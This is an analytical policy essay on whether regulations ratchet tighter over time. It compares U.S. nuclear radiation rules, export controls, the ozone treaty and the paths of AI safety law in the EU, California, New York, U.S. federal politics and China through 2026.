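Both essays treat American nuclear power as a case of regulators tightening rules until building plants became uneconomic. The main safety standard in this account is ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, sets maximum radiation doses of 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. Under ALARA, a plant that meets these limits must still try to reduce doses.

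International experts recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable" in 1959, and American regulators changed "practicable" to "reasonably achievable" in 1975–76, according to the Health Physics Society. Under the definition in the NRC's *ALARA*, plants must make "every reasonable effort" to reduce exposure, taking into account the state of technology, the cost of improvements compared with their benefits, and the public interest in using nuclear energy.

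The standard follows from the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. On that assumption, every reduction in dose has some benefit, so a plant has to weigh the benefit against the cost. The NRC's guidance values one person-rem (one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people) at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. A shield that prevents 10 person-rem is therefore worth $52,000. If it costs $80,000, the plant can do without it. If a cheaper design later cuts the cost to $40,000, the plant should install it, so the requirement becomes stricter without any amendment to the rule.

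Under the written standard, this process stops when the next improvement costs more than it is worth. But the NRC concluded in July 2026 that people had often applied the standard "without a reasonable stopping point". Many companies spend well above $5,200 to prevent a person-rem. They risk punishment if they do too little but only lose money if they do too much. In 2021 the agency rejected petitions to abolish ALARA, saying the standard required only reasonable measures. It still describes the written standard that way, but now accepts that practice became stricter.

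Nobody could end this process by proving low doses harmless. About 20% of Americans are expected to die of solid cancers from all causes, so even large studies can't detect a few extra deaths from tiny doses. Barnett had a similar worry about AI, that officials would have no natural stopping point if nobody could show they had met a standard.

### Why reactors became expensive

Regulation made reactors more expensive, but researchers disagree about how much. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a supporter of nuclear power, estimated in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tighter regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after adjusting for inflation. During the 1970s, new requirements increased the steel needed for a plant of a given output by 41% and the piping by 50%. Rules also changed while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work and pay interest during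 the delays.

Later work attributes less of the cost increase to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the costs of American plants over five decades. Indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the building that encloses the reactor more than doubled from 1976 to 2017, only partly because of safety rules. In recent projects, workers were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Some of the supervision may have been a response to regulation, which would narrow the gap between this study and Cohen's estimate.

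Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* that costs rose much less in many other countries than in the United States, and fell in some. Those countries also regulated radiation, so safety rules alone do not make reactors unaffordable. The way Americans wrote the rules and managed construction probably mattered a great deal.

Demand for new reactors also collapsed. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis, and utilities had ordered reactors expecting that growth to continue. Growth then slowed sharply and interest rates rose. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, including those ordered well before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 led to stricter rules. Decades later, cheap natural gas made new reactors unattractive again.

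Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 large new reactors, but companies have finished only two, so permission was not the main obstacle in the most recent wave. The two finished reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, came into service about seven years late, and their total cost rose from an estimated $14 billion to about $35 billion. Their main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt during construction. American nuclear power is therefore evidence that regulation can combine with bad management and weak demand to stop an industry from growing, but it is a poor example of regulation amounting to a ban.

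### Loosening the radiation rules since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, and to consider adopting fixed limits. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the Energy Department, which regulates many of its own reactors, has already dropped ALARA. In July 2026 the NRC proposed dropping ALARA too, but kept the model because it had found no scientific agreement on a safe dose or a better model.

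The NRC has instead proposed stopping points as a matter of policy. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, explain that plants could ignore projected public doses below 25 millirem a year, a quarter of the public limit. At or above that level, they could weigh the cost of further protection against its benefits. Training would be compulsory for workers above 100 millirem a year, and individual monitoring would remain compulsory above 500. Regulators can therefore stop requiring ever more protection without proving that the remaining risk is zero.

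The NRC (2026) told the public that its dose limits "remain unchanged", which is true of the standard limits, but the proposal would add exceptions. Kriha and colleagues note that a worker could receive twice the annual limit in one year if the five-year total stayed low enough, and that plants could apply case by case for higher dose limits for the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the agency still accepts the scientific model behind ALARA.

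The NRC estimates that its proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year. The country has fewer than 100 power reactors, so even if all the savings went to them, each would save only about $100,000 a year, which is tiny compared with the cost of Vogtle. The estimate leaves out benefits that the agency couldn't quantify, and the chairman, Ho Nieh, expects the main gains to come from new, smaller designs. Still, such a small estimate is hard to reconcile with the idea that ALARA alone made nuclear power uneconomic.

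Existing plants would not have to change their radiation programmes to comply with the new rules, so companies that have trained staff and bought equipment for ALARA may continue much as before. If they do, practice will loosen less than the written rule.

The NRC had planned to finish the rule by November 23, 2026 (NRC, *Rulemaking Activities Planned*, 2026), but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. A narrower rule, made final in October, lets companies support a licence application with test data from reactors built for the Energy Department or the military (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The agency is also working on a 553-page proposal to revise reactor licensing much more broadly, which Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, calls possibly its most consequential in a generation.

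Growing demand for electricity from AI data centres is one reason for the hurry, and the NRC's radiation proposal cites global competition in AI. The AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* objects that reactors often take 10 to 20 years to develop, which is too long to keep pace with AI, and that weaker rules could raise the risk of a catastrophe. The objection about timing is strong for new designs, but it doesn't settle whether ALARA was a good rule. For decades, few companies had a reason to fight ALARA because there was little demand for new reactors.

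### When an expiry date does not end a restriction

A law normally stays in force if legislators do nothing. An expiry date is supposed to reverse this, and sometimes it does. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture of many semi-automatic assault weapons for civilian use, but only for ten years. Supporters couldn't win a vote to renew the ban, and it lapsed in September 2004. A 1988 law against guns that metal detectors can't find also had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it in 1998, 2003 and 2013 because few legislators wanted to defend such guns.

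American export controls stayed in force even when the law authorizing them lapsed. Congress extended the Export Administration Act of 1979 several times but also let it expire. From the autumn of 1990 to August 2018, the act was in force for a little over two years. For the rest of that time, presidents declared a national emergency and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to keep the same regulations in place.

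When the act was about to lapse for the last time, in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared an emergency to keep its controls in force. He justified this partly by the expiry itself, declaring that in light of it, foreigners' unrestricted access to American technology was an extraordinary threat. The emergency had to be renewed every year, and presidents renewed it each August for 17 years. Enforcement was weaker under the emergency law because its maximum penalties were lower for some years, but exporters still needed licences.

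The expiry date did not end the controls because a president could continue them under another law. This also removed some of the pressure to write a replacement. Business groups and supporters of stricter controls disagreed about what a new act should contain, and neither side faced a date when the controls would stop. Congress finally passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the 2018 defence bill, when concern about China was growing. The act has no expiry date, and it required officials to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed control. The chip restrictions since 2022 are based on it, so they will continue unless somebody decides to change them.

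Governments can also meet a demand for expiry dates by adding them to rules that hardly matter. In April 2025 Trump ordered several energy agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to add expiry dates to their regulations. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) excluded most of the agency's regulations, because the order exempted permitting systems and rules that the law requires. The regulations it covered included hearing procedures that nobody had ever used and duplicate instructions on keeping records. The agency can extend each date any number of times.

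Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* reports that the selected rules will expire on January 8, 2027, unless the NRC extends them. The agency had also selected a requirement to assess how new reactors would withstand the impact of a large aircraft, but after serious objections it withdrew that requirement's sunset date and promised a separate decision. Rules are therefore most likely to expire on time when nobody needs them.

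### A treaty that its members planned to tighten

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The best known were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. The first targets were modest, but negotiators expected the science to improve, so they required members to review the controls at least every four years from 1990, with advice from expert panels.

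Members of the treaty can tighten the target for a chemical already on the list through an "adjustment". They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The decision binds every member about six months after formal notice, without new ratification. A single government can't block the new target, whereas in CoCom it could have. To add a chemical, members must pass an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

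Members soon used adjustments to tighten the CFC targets for developed countries.

| Meeting | Target for the main CFCs, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 50% less by 1998–99 |
| London, 1990 | 100% less by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 100% less by 1996 |

The Montreal Protocol first set a target of cutting CFCs by half. Members later agreed to phase them out completely, then made the deadline four years earlier. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money from a fund that the richer members set up. Members also exempted essential uses such as asthma inhalers, because patients needed time to switch.

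The procedure was only one cause of this expansion. Soon after governments signed the treaty, scientists confirmed that chlorine from CFCs was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and companies were developing substitutes. Without the procedure, governments would probably still have tightened the limits, but ratifying a new agreement each time would have taken longer. The United States, for example, took six years to ratify the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons. These chemicals had replaced CFCs and don't damage the ozone layer, but they warm the climate, so the amendment also widened the treaty's purpose.

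Much stricter targets followed the first ones of 1987, as an opponent warning of a slippery slope could have predicted. But members had stated in the text that the targets might tighten, tied any tightening to regular scientific reviews and agreed in advance on who could vote for it. Review provisions in AI laws rarely go that far, since most leave any change to a later decision with no deadline.

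## The path of AI safety law from 2023 to 2026

The European Union has postponed several deadlines in its AI law, in some cases weeks before companies had to comply, whereas the members of the ozone treaty kept moving theirs earlier. In the United States, California and New York passed narrower laws than their sponsors first proposed. At the federal level, President Trump revoked the main duties on frontier developers. China has added rules almost every year. These four paths of AI law cover only a few years, and they look quite different depending on whether one counts laws passed, duties in force or penalties.

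### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use, banning a few uses and setting strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the Parliament and the member governments added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 probably made that chapter stricter, but it can't be the only reason for the chapter, because governments had begun discussing such models a year earlier.

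The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, inform companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of many open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. A developer whose model poses systemic risk, usually because its training crossed the compute threshold, must also notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

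The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on uses such as social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
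| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps | Not in the 2024 Act | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The duties for general-purpose models have therefore survived intact and on schedule. In 2025, most leading developers signed a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties, although Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and by early December it was not known to have used it.

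### What the Digital Omnibus delayed and added

The new dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. Parliament approved it in June 2026 (European Parliament's *AI Act*, 2026). The Council approved it on June 29 (EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), less than five weeks before the main high-risk duties were due to start.

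The best-supported reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows the EU's official standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Without the standards, companies have to guess what phrases such as "appropriate level of accuracy" require. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The Omnibus cites the missing standards as a reason for the postponement.

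Business groups had also been asking for lighter rules, and supporters presented the Omnibus as a way to make Europe more competitive. Nobody can say how much delay this pressure would have produced if the standards had been finished on time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. That criticism fairly describes the main change, since almost all the high-risk duties are still in the Act.

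The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties begin once the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. The final law uses only the dates. If the standards are late again, the duties will still start unless opponents persuade legislators to pass another delay.

ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, by the public policy scholar Philip Haynes, notes that the Omnibus also tightened the Act by expanding restrictions on intimate deepfakes and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A few months earlier, people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children on a huge scale. The timing suggests that the scandal led to these restrictions, and the harm was easy for legislators to explain. The US Congress had acted on the same harm in 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a complaint.

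### How a failed bill preceded SB 53

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
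| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and of some fine-tuned versions | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write one before training, follow it and publish an edited copy | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
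| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down fully | No duty |
| Security | Protect the model from theft and misuse before training begins | Describe in the safety plan how the company protects its models |
| Release | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; publish a report on the model |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty, but large developers must say how far they used outside evaluators |
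| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Risks from the company's own use | Assess them before using the model | Large developers send the state regular summaries |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |
| Cloud computing | Operators must identify customers who buy enough computing to train a covered model | No duty |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat, if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |
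| Changing the definition | A new state board could do it from 2027 | The legislature |

SB 53 dropped every duty in SB 1047 that could have stopped a company from training or releasing a model, and kept mostly duties to disclose information. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final votes. SB 53 also has much lower penalties. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm would have been $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

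The weight of each bill's duties is a likelier reason for this difference than Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047. In his veto message, he complained that the bill applied only to large, expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. But SB 53 also applies only to large models, at the same compute threshold. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, and several prominent Democrats in Congress had asked Newsom to veto it. Anthropic had given the amended SB 1047 lukewarm support, but endorsed SB 53.

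SB 1047 failed, but it probably helped SB 53 pass. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he also asked a group of academics to advise on frontier models. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Newsom presented SB 53 as building on it. But models also became more capable between the two bills, which might have led to some law even without SB 1047.

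A researcher counting how restrictions grow will record SB 53 as a narrow first restriction that might later expand if the count starts with enacted laws, but as a retreat from a broad proposal by the same sponsor in the same legislature if it starts with bills. SB 53 also fits Volokh's warning about modest proposals from people who openly want more, because Wiener plainly wanted more, but California does not appear to have broadened the law so far.

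SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the state does not appear to have penalised anyone under it. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards that its safety plan called for. That would violate SB 53, which makes a company's published promises binding. OpenAI denied the accusation. Only the Attorney General can take a company to court for breaking those promises.

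### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. It was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it on the model of California's law. The rewritten law doesn't ban risky releases, and its maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created a supervisory office in its Department of Financial Services, which gives the state a permanent staff that California's law doesn't provide. The duties begin on January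 1, 2027, so officials can't enforce them yet.

Hochul said that building on California's framework would create a common standard for the two largest technology states. Her explanation matches the text of the law, which is strong evidence that New York copied California. Companies also benefit, because similar laws cost less to follow than different ones. Copying spread the restriction to a second state but removed the stricter parts of New York's version, which a simple count of state laws would not show.

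Copies have fared worse elsewhere. In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. In February 2026, the White House told legislators that it opposed the bill, which then failed. Shipan and Volden's smoking study suggests that such laws are more likely to pass in the full-time legislatures of California and New York than in Utah's, which meets for 45 days a year. But because the White House intervened, the bill's failure is weak evidence about part-time legislatures.

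### The federal order that lasted fifteen months

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created the first federal duties aimed at frontier models. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model above the compute threshold, how they were protecting it and how it performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their clusters. Commerce began collecting information in early 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but never finalized it.

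President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He had campaigned on repealing it, and he didn't need a vote in Congress because it was an executive order. The reporting duty had been in force too briefly for many companies to build their business around it, so few had a reason to defend it.

One part of the Biden policy that survived was the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers. It was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and kept working. The government lost the power to demand information but kept staff who know how to use such information. It can still use export-control law, as it did against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

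### The rising price of preemption

Since 2025, the federal debate has mostly been about whether to preempt state AI laws. Supporters say developers can't follow fifty different sets of rules. Opponents reply that a national law would replace working state laws with weaker rules or none.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Federal duties offered in return | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Budget bill | Ten-year halt to enforcing most AI laws | None | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
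| November 2025 | Language for other bills | Halt to enforcement | None agreed | Left out of the annual defence bill |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Federal lawsuits and conditions on grants | None, but a call for a national law | In force |
| June 2026 | Obernolte–Trahan draft | Three-year freeze on laws about AI development | Audits twice a year | House Democrats objected |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | A uniform national standard | Safety plans, audits and incident reports | Before Congress |
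| September 2026 | Senate draft | Override of state AI laws | Duty of care and a power to block models | Talks stalled |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft | Override of some state laws | Outside evaluation and a limited power to block models | Under revision |

The first attempt to preempt state AI laws offered the states' defenders no concessions, and it failed by 98 votes. Republican leaders tried again that autumn (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) and failed again. Trump then acted without Congress. In an order of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) points out that California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI rules since 2016 than any other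 state.

A president can't block state AI laws by executive order, as Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) points out in response to the many headlines reporting that Trump had done so. Displacing a state law takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. The order can still discourage states from passing new laws, as the White House's opposition may have done in Utah. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal preemption move since the order.

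From June 2026 the proposals included real federal duties. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would also have written existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft would have required audits of the leading laboratories every six months, but Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

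Seven weeks later, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), again with Trahan's support. Its main requirements would be model documentation, risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, with additional requirements for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The independent audits would go beyond what SB 53 requires. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for the bill to include new language on containing AI systems after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

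State laws seem to have prompted proposals for federal duties, because people who wanted to remove the state laws had to offer something in return. This resembles the snowball effect in Shipan and Volden's study, but one level of government higher. The bill's summary supports this reading, since it lists avoiding a patchwork of state rules as a purpose. But alarm about AI was growing over the same months and could have produced stronger federal proposals without any state laws. Congress has not passed any of these proposals so far, so they have not removed any state laws.

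### Alarm and deadlock in September 2026

In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating an AI bill with Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms, which Reuters had obtained. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The power to block releases would go further than anything in SB 53 or in the FRONTIER Act's listed duties, and would revive the most contested part of SB 1047 in a stronger form.

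That month an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by 2030. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development, and AI stocks fell around the world. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report, describes growing alarm as the negotiations continued. The talks had begun before this alarm. Cruz had already scheduled a committee session on a bill before the August recess and then cancelled it.

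The alarm did not bring the Senate talks to an agreement either. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported little consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. On September 16 a bipartisan group led by Trahan and Don Beyer urged House leaders to act at once (Representative Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

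Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate. In October, Democrats proposed a draft on suing developers for harm and a separate plan for catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite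 it.

Safety advocates criticised the bill for being too weak, while David Sacks criticised it for covering too many companies. Both complaints can be right, because a law with a low compute threshold covers more companies but can still be weakened by a high burden of proof. The draft fits the idea that an established company may prefer a single national rule that binds its rivals over a variety of state rules. However, one leaked draft is weak evidence of motive, and Anthropic had supported state laws it could have fought.

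### What the November elections changed

Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and AI became an issue in the contest to lead them in the Senate. Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Chuck Schumer for the post, proposed requiring independent evaluation of leading AI companies and making them liable for the harm their products cause (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He also wanted to change Senate procedures that let powerful interests hold up bills indefinitely (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) sent both candidates a letter asking for outside evaluation, a select committee on AI and consideration of a ban on AI systems that improve themselves.

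The elections change who controls the agenda more than they change how many votes are available to pass a law. From January, Democrats will choose committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote. But according to Hickenlooper's letter, the party could hold at most 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome a filibuster and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto if every senator votes. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the Trump administration. If both chambers don't pass the FRONTIER Act before the old Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

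Voters are less divided than Congress. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI. But legislators can't learn from such a general question whether voters want published reports or a power to block models, which is what the negotiators were arguing about.

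### China's rules from algorithms to labels

China instead made a separate rule for each kind of AI service. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also censors the internet, wrote most of them with other ministries.

| In force | Covers | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Algorithms that recommend content or products | A public register of algorithms; users can turn recommendations off |
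| January 2023 | Synthetic media, such as face swaps and cloned voices | Labels on content that could mislead; consent from people whose face or voice is edited |
| August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | Duties about training data; safety assessments for services that could influence public opinion |
| September 2025 | AI-generated text, images, sound and video | Visible labels and hidden markers; platforms must check for them |

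The later rules require providers of synthetic media and generative AI to register their algorithms under the procedure created by the 2022 rule. When ChatGPT appeared, officials already had a register, forms and staff, and they published a draft rule on generative AI less than five months later. This is the clearest case in AI law of Volokh's lowered costs, because the later texts refer to the earlier procedure by name.

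The register explains how officials could act so quickly, but they might have done as much without it. The Communist Party has controlled published information for decades, and a new way of producing text and images would have worried it anyway. Officials finished the synthetic-media rule days before ChatGPT's release, so the release can explain only the later rules. There is little evidence about how much each cause mattered because officials made these decisions in private.

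China also relaxed some of its proposed rules. The April 2023 draft on generative AI would have made providers responsible for ensuring that their training data was true and accurate, and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version called for "effective measures" to improve the data, replaced the new fines with penalties in existing laws, and exempted AI that companies develop without offering it to the public. Chinese companies and scholars had argued that the draft would hold the industry back. The government listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025.

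Some of the tightening came through a technical standard of February 2024, which set thresholds that are not in the 2023 rule. When providers test a model, at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

Chinese officials have also enforced their rules far more visibly than officials elsewhere. They had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. In the first months of a campaign against AI misuse that began in April 2025, they acted against more than 3,500 AI products. Most of this enforcement concerns illegal content, fraud and unregistered services. China's binding rules contain much less about the catastrophic risks that California's law is meant to address, so having more rules doesn't mean that China regulates those risks more strictly.

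### Coding the four paths

The table uses the five outcomes to classify each rule as it stood in early December 2026. It compares the rule's text with the first enacted version, so a postponed duty still counts as part of the law.

| Path | First binding rule | Duties in force | Known enforcement | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | AI Act, 2024 | Yes | No fines | Stall |
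| EU, high-risk systems | AI Act, 2024 | Not until December 2027 | None possible | Stall, with a later start |
| EU, banned uses | AI Act, 2024 | Yes | No fines | Expansion |
| California | SB 53, 2025 | Yes | No penalties | Stall |
| New York | RAISE Act, 2025 | Not until January 2027 | None possible | Too early to code |
| US federal government | Executive Order 14110, 2023 | No | Commerce collected reports in 2024 | Reversal |
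| China | Recommendation rule, 2022 | Yes | Registration and removal of products | Expansion |

Others could reasonably code two of these cases differently. If we judged the EU's high-risk rules by what companies must do today, the Omnibus would count as a temporary reversal. If we treated the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 as the first version, the rewritten law would also count as a reversal, because it is weaker on release and penalties. Treating the states as one path would instead show an expansion, from one state with a frontier law to two.

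The code for China is the most certain, because its rules have come to cover more items and impose more duties over four and a half years. China's first rule will also reach its five-year assessment before the others, in March 2027, while the AI Act will reach that point in August 2029.

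## How often first restrictions expand

None of the AI rules has reached its fifth year, so it is too early to tell from them how often first restrictions expand. Older technology restrictions could supply a base rate, the share of first restrictions that later expanded, but nobody appears to have counted them systematically. Such a count would list every first restriction in a set of countries and years, including forgotten ones, and check whether each had expanded after a fixed time.

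The closest available dataset covers rules on false or misleading information. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026) tracks these rules around the world and separates a country's first rule from its later amendments. The number of binding instruments rose from 205 at the end of 2023 to 271 at the end of 2025. This shows that regulation is spreading, but not necessarily that existing rules are getting wider, because a country's first rule also raises the total. The dataset also records 34 instruments that governments repealed, withdrew or replaced, or that courts struck down. These aren't all retreats, since a replacement may be stricter than the original. Governments adopted 92 binding instruments in the last three years, and these have had little time to expand or shrink.

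### How long laws last

Studies of whether policies survive are more rigorous, although they don't measure whether policies expand. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, follows more than 800 policies that American states have put to referendums since 1900, each decided within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Measures that narrowly passed should be much like those that narrowly failed, so a later difference between the two groups is probably due to the vote. This comparison avoids most of the common-cause problem that makes slippery slopes hard to study.

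Winning a close vote raised the chance that a measure was in force 100 years later from just under 40% to just under 80%. Most of the narrowly failed measures that eventually became law did so within the first few decades.

Freitas-Groff also checked whether passing a measure led to a backlash or to a stricter version of the same policy, as when a ban on one type of hen cage leads to a ban on the next type. The study found only slight signs of either. It also did not find that policies built up their own support over time, as some theories of policy feedback would predict. The best-fitting explanation was that people stop paying attention after the vote, which leaves most policies unchanged.

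AI policies may be less persistent, because AI gets a lot of news coverage and policies that got more coverage before the vote were less persistent. In a smaller sample of proposals in Congress, Freitas-Groff found that failed ones often passed later in a weaker form. Similarly, California's SB 1047 failed, and the weaker SB 53 passed later.

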